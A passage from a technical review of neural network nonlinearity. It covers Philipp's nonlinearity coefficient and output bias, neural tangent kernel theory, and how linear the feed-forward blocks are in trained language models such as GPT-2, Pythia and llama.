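A correlation between the initial coefficient and later errors doesn't prove that nonlinearity causes the errors. Networks with high coefficients also tend to be deeper and to have unusual activation functions. Philipp acknowledged that an experimenter could change the strength of the correlation almost at will by choosing which designs to include.

Many networks that started with a coefficient in the recommended range of 1 to 5 still did poorly, some no better than random guessing. No single value in the range suited every type of network.

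Output bias, which is neuron bias in the last layer, is a separate cause of failure. In the 2018 study, every network whose outputs were typically more than 1,000 times as large as their variation over the data had high errors on new data, even if its coefficient was low. On waveform-noise, networks with a high output bias couldn't fit their training data. In the later study, only networks with an initial output bias below about 10 reached the lowest errors.

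Philipp then found that networks with a very high bias could train and generalise once the training procedure corrected the bias of the outputs and removed the influence of neuron bias on the weight updates. Output bias is therefore harmful largely because standard training handles it badly. High nonlinearity seems to be a more basic obstacle, since all the networks that generalised well on the original datasets finished training with a low nonlinearity coefficient.

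The best evidence for a causal role comes from experiments that change the nonlinearity and little else. These include the sawtooth experiments and Philipp's experiments, in which adding a straight line to the activation function greatly reduced the errors of badly designed networks. The exceptional waveform-noise network suggests that the nonlinearity left after training is what matters, and that the initial nonlinearity matters because it usually limits how far the final value can fall.

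This evidence is narrow. The largest dataset had 70,000 examples, every task was classification, and each fully connected architecture had only one random initialization. Philipp had no validation set for the convolutional networks and chose their learning rates by test error, so their reported test errors are somewhat too low.

### A theoretical link to learning

Combette and colleagues used infinite-width theory to relate a network's initial state to how it trains. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. In very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, this kernel hardly changes during training, so its initial value determines what the network learns quickly, slowly or not at all.

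Combette and colleagues studied tanh and similar functions, with the initial weight variance set to the value at which the signal is just about to vanish. They proved that the kernel of an infinitely deep network is then proportional to the correlation between the untrained network's outputs. A training step on one input therefore has a large effect on another if the untrained network gives them similar outputs, and little effect if it gives them unrelated outputs.

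This matches Philipp's calculation for the first training step, in which highly nonlinear networks barely improved on new data. The two approaches also favour similar networks, although Philipp rejected the edge of chaos as a general design goal. A plain tanh network at this starting point has a coefficient below 1.2 at any depth, within the recommended range.

The theory covers only networks so wide that their kernel stays fixed during training. Large practical models learn new features as they train, so the theory doesn't describe them.

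### Trained language models

If the activation function still determined nonlinearity after training, feed-forward blocks with the same activation function would be about equally nonlinear. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) found large differences between them. The study fitted the best linear function to each of the 12 feed-forward blocks in three trained language models and measured the share of the output's variance that it reproduced:

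| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia | llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia are the same size and both use GELU. In a wide block with random weights and standard Gaussian pre-activations, a linear function would reproduce about 72% of the variance at any depth, because that is GELU's linear share. In the trained models, some blocks are almost perfectly linear and others are far less linear than this, and the pattern differs between the two models. These differences must come from what the models learned, which is also the conclusion in the paper's subtitle.

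The variance of trained representations is also very uneven. In GPT-2, one output feature of the feed-forward blocks has about 100 times the median variance, and the inputs vary about 30 million times more in some directions than in others. On such data, a linear model trained by gradient descent can fit much worse than the best linear model, which makes a block look more nonlinear than it is.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) examined when feed-forward blocks need their nonlinearity to process individual words or word pieces. The computation was close to linear in the vast majority of cases and depended strongly on the nonlinearity in only a small minority. In four layers, removing the nonlinearity improved performance.

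A linear rule could identify the cases that needed the nonlinearity, using 769 parameters in models that represent each token by 768 numbers. The rule had to use context, because lists of tokens that usually needed the nonlinearity in one set of texts did not predict which tokens needed it in another. The correlations were 0.04 within Wikipedia and −0.06 between different kinds of text.

The two results are compatible if the few strongly nonlinear cases account for much of a block's variance, because the average over all cases can then be quite nonlinear even though most cases are not. Both results are consistent with Philipp's finding that good networks end up only mildly nonlinear, but neither tests the recommended range. Both concern single blocks, and the skip connections around those blocks make the whole model more linear than its blocks.
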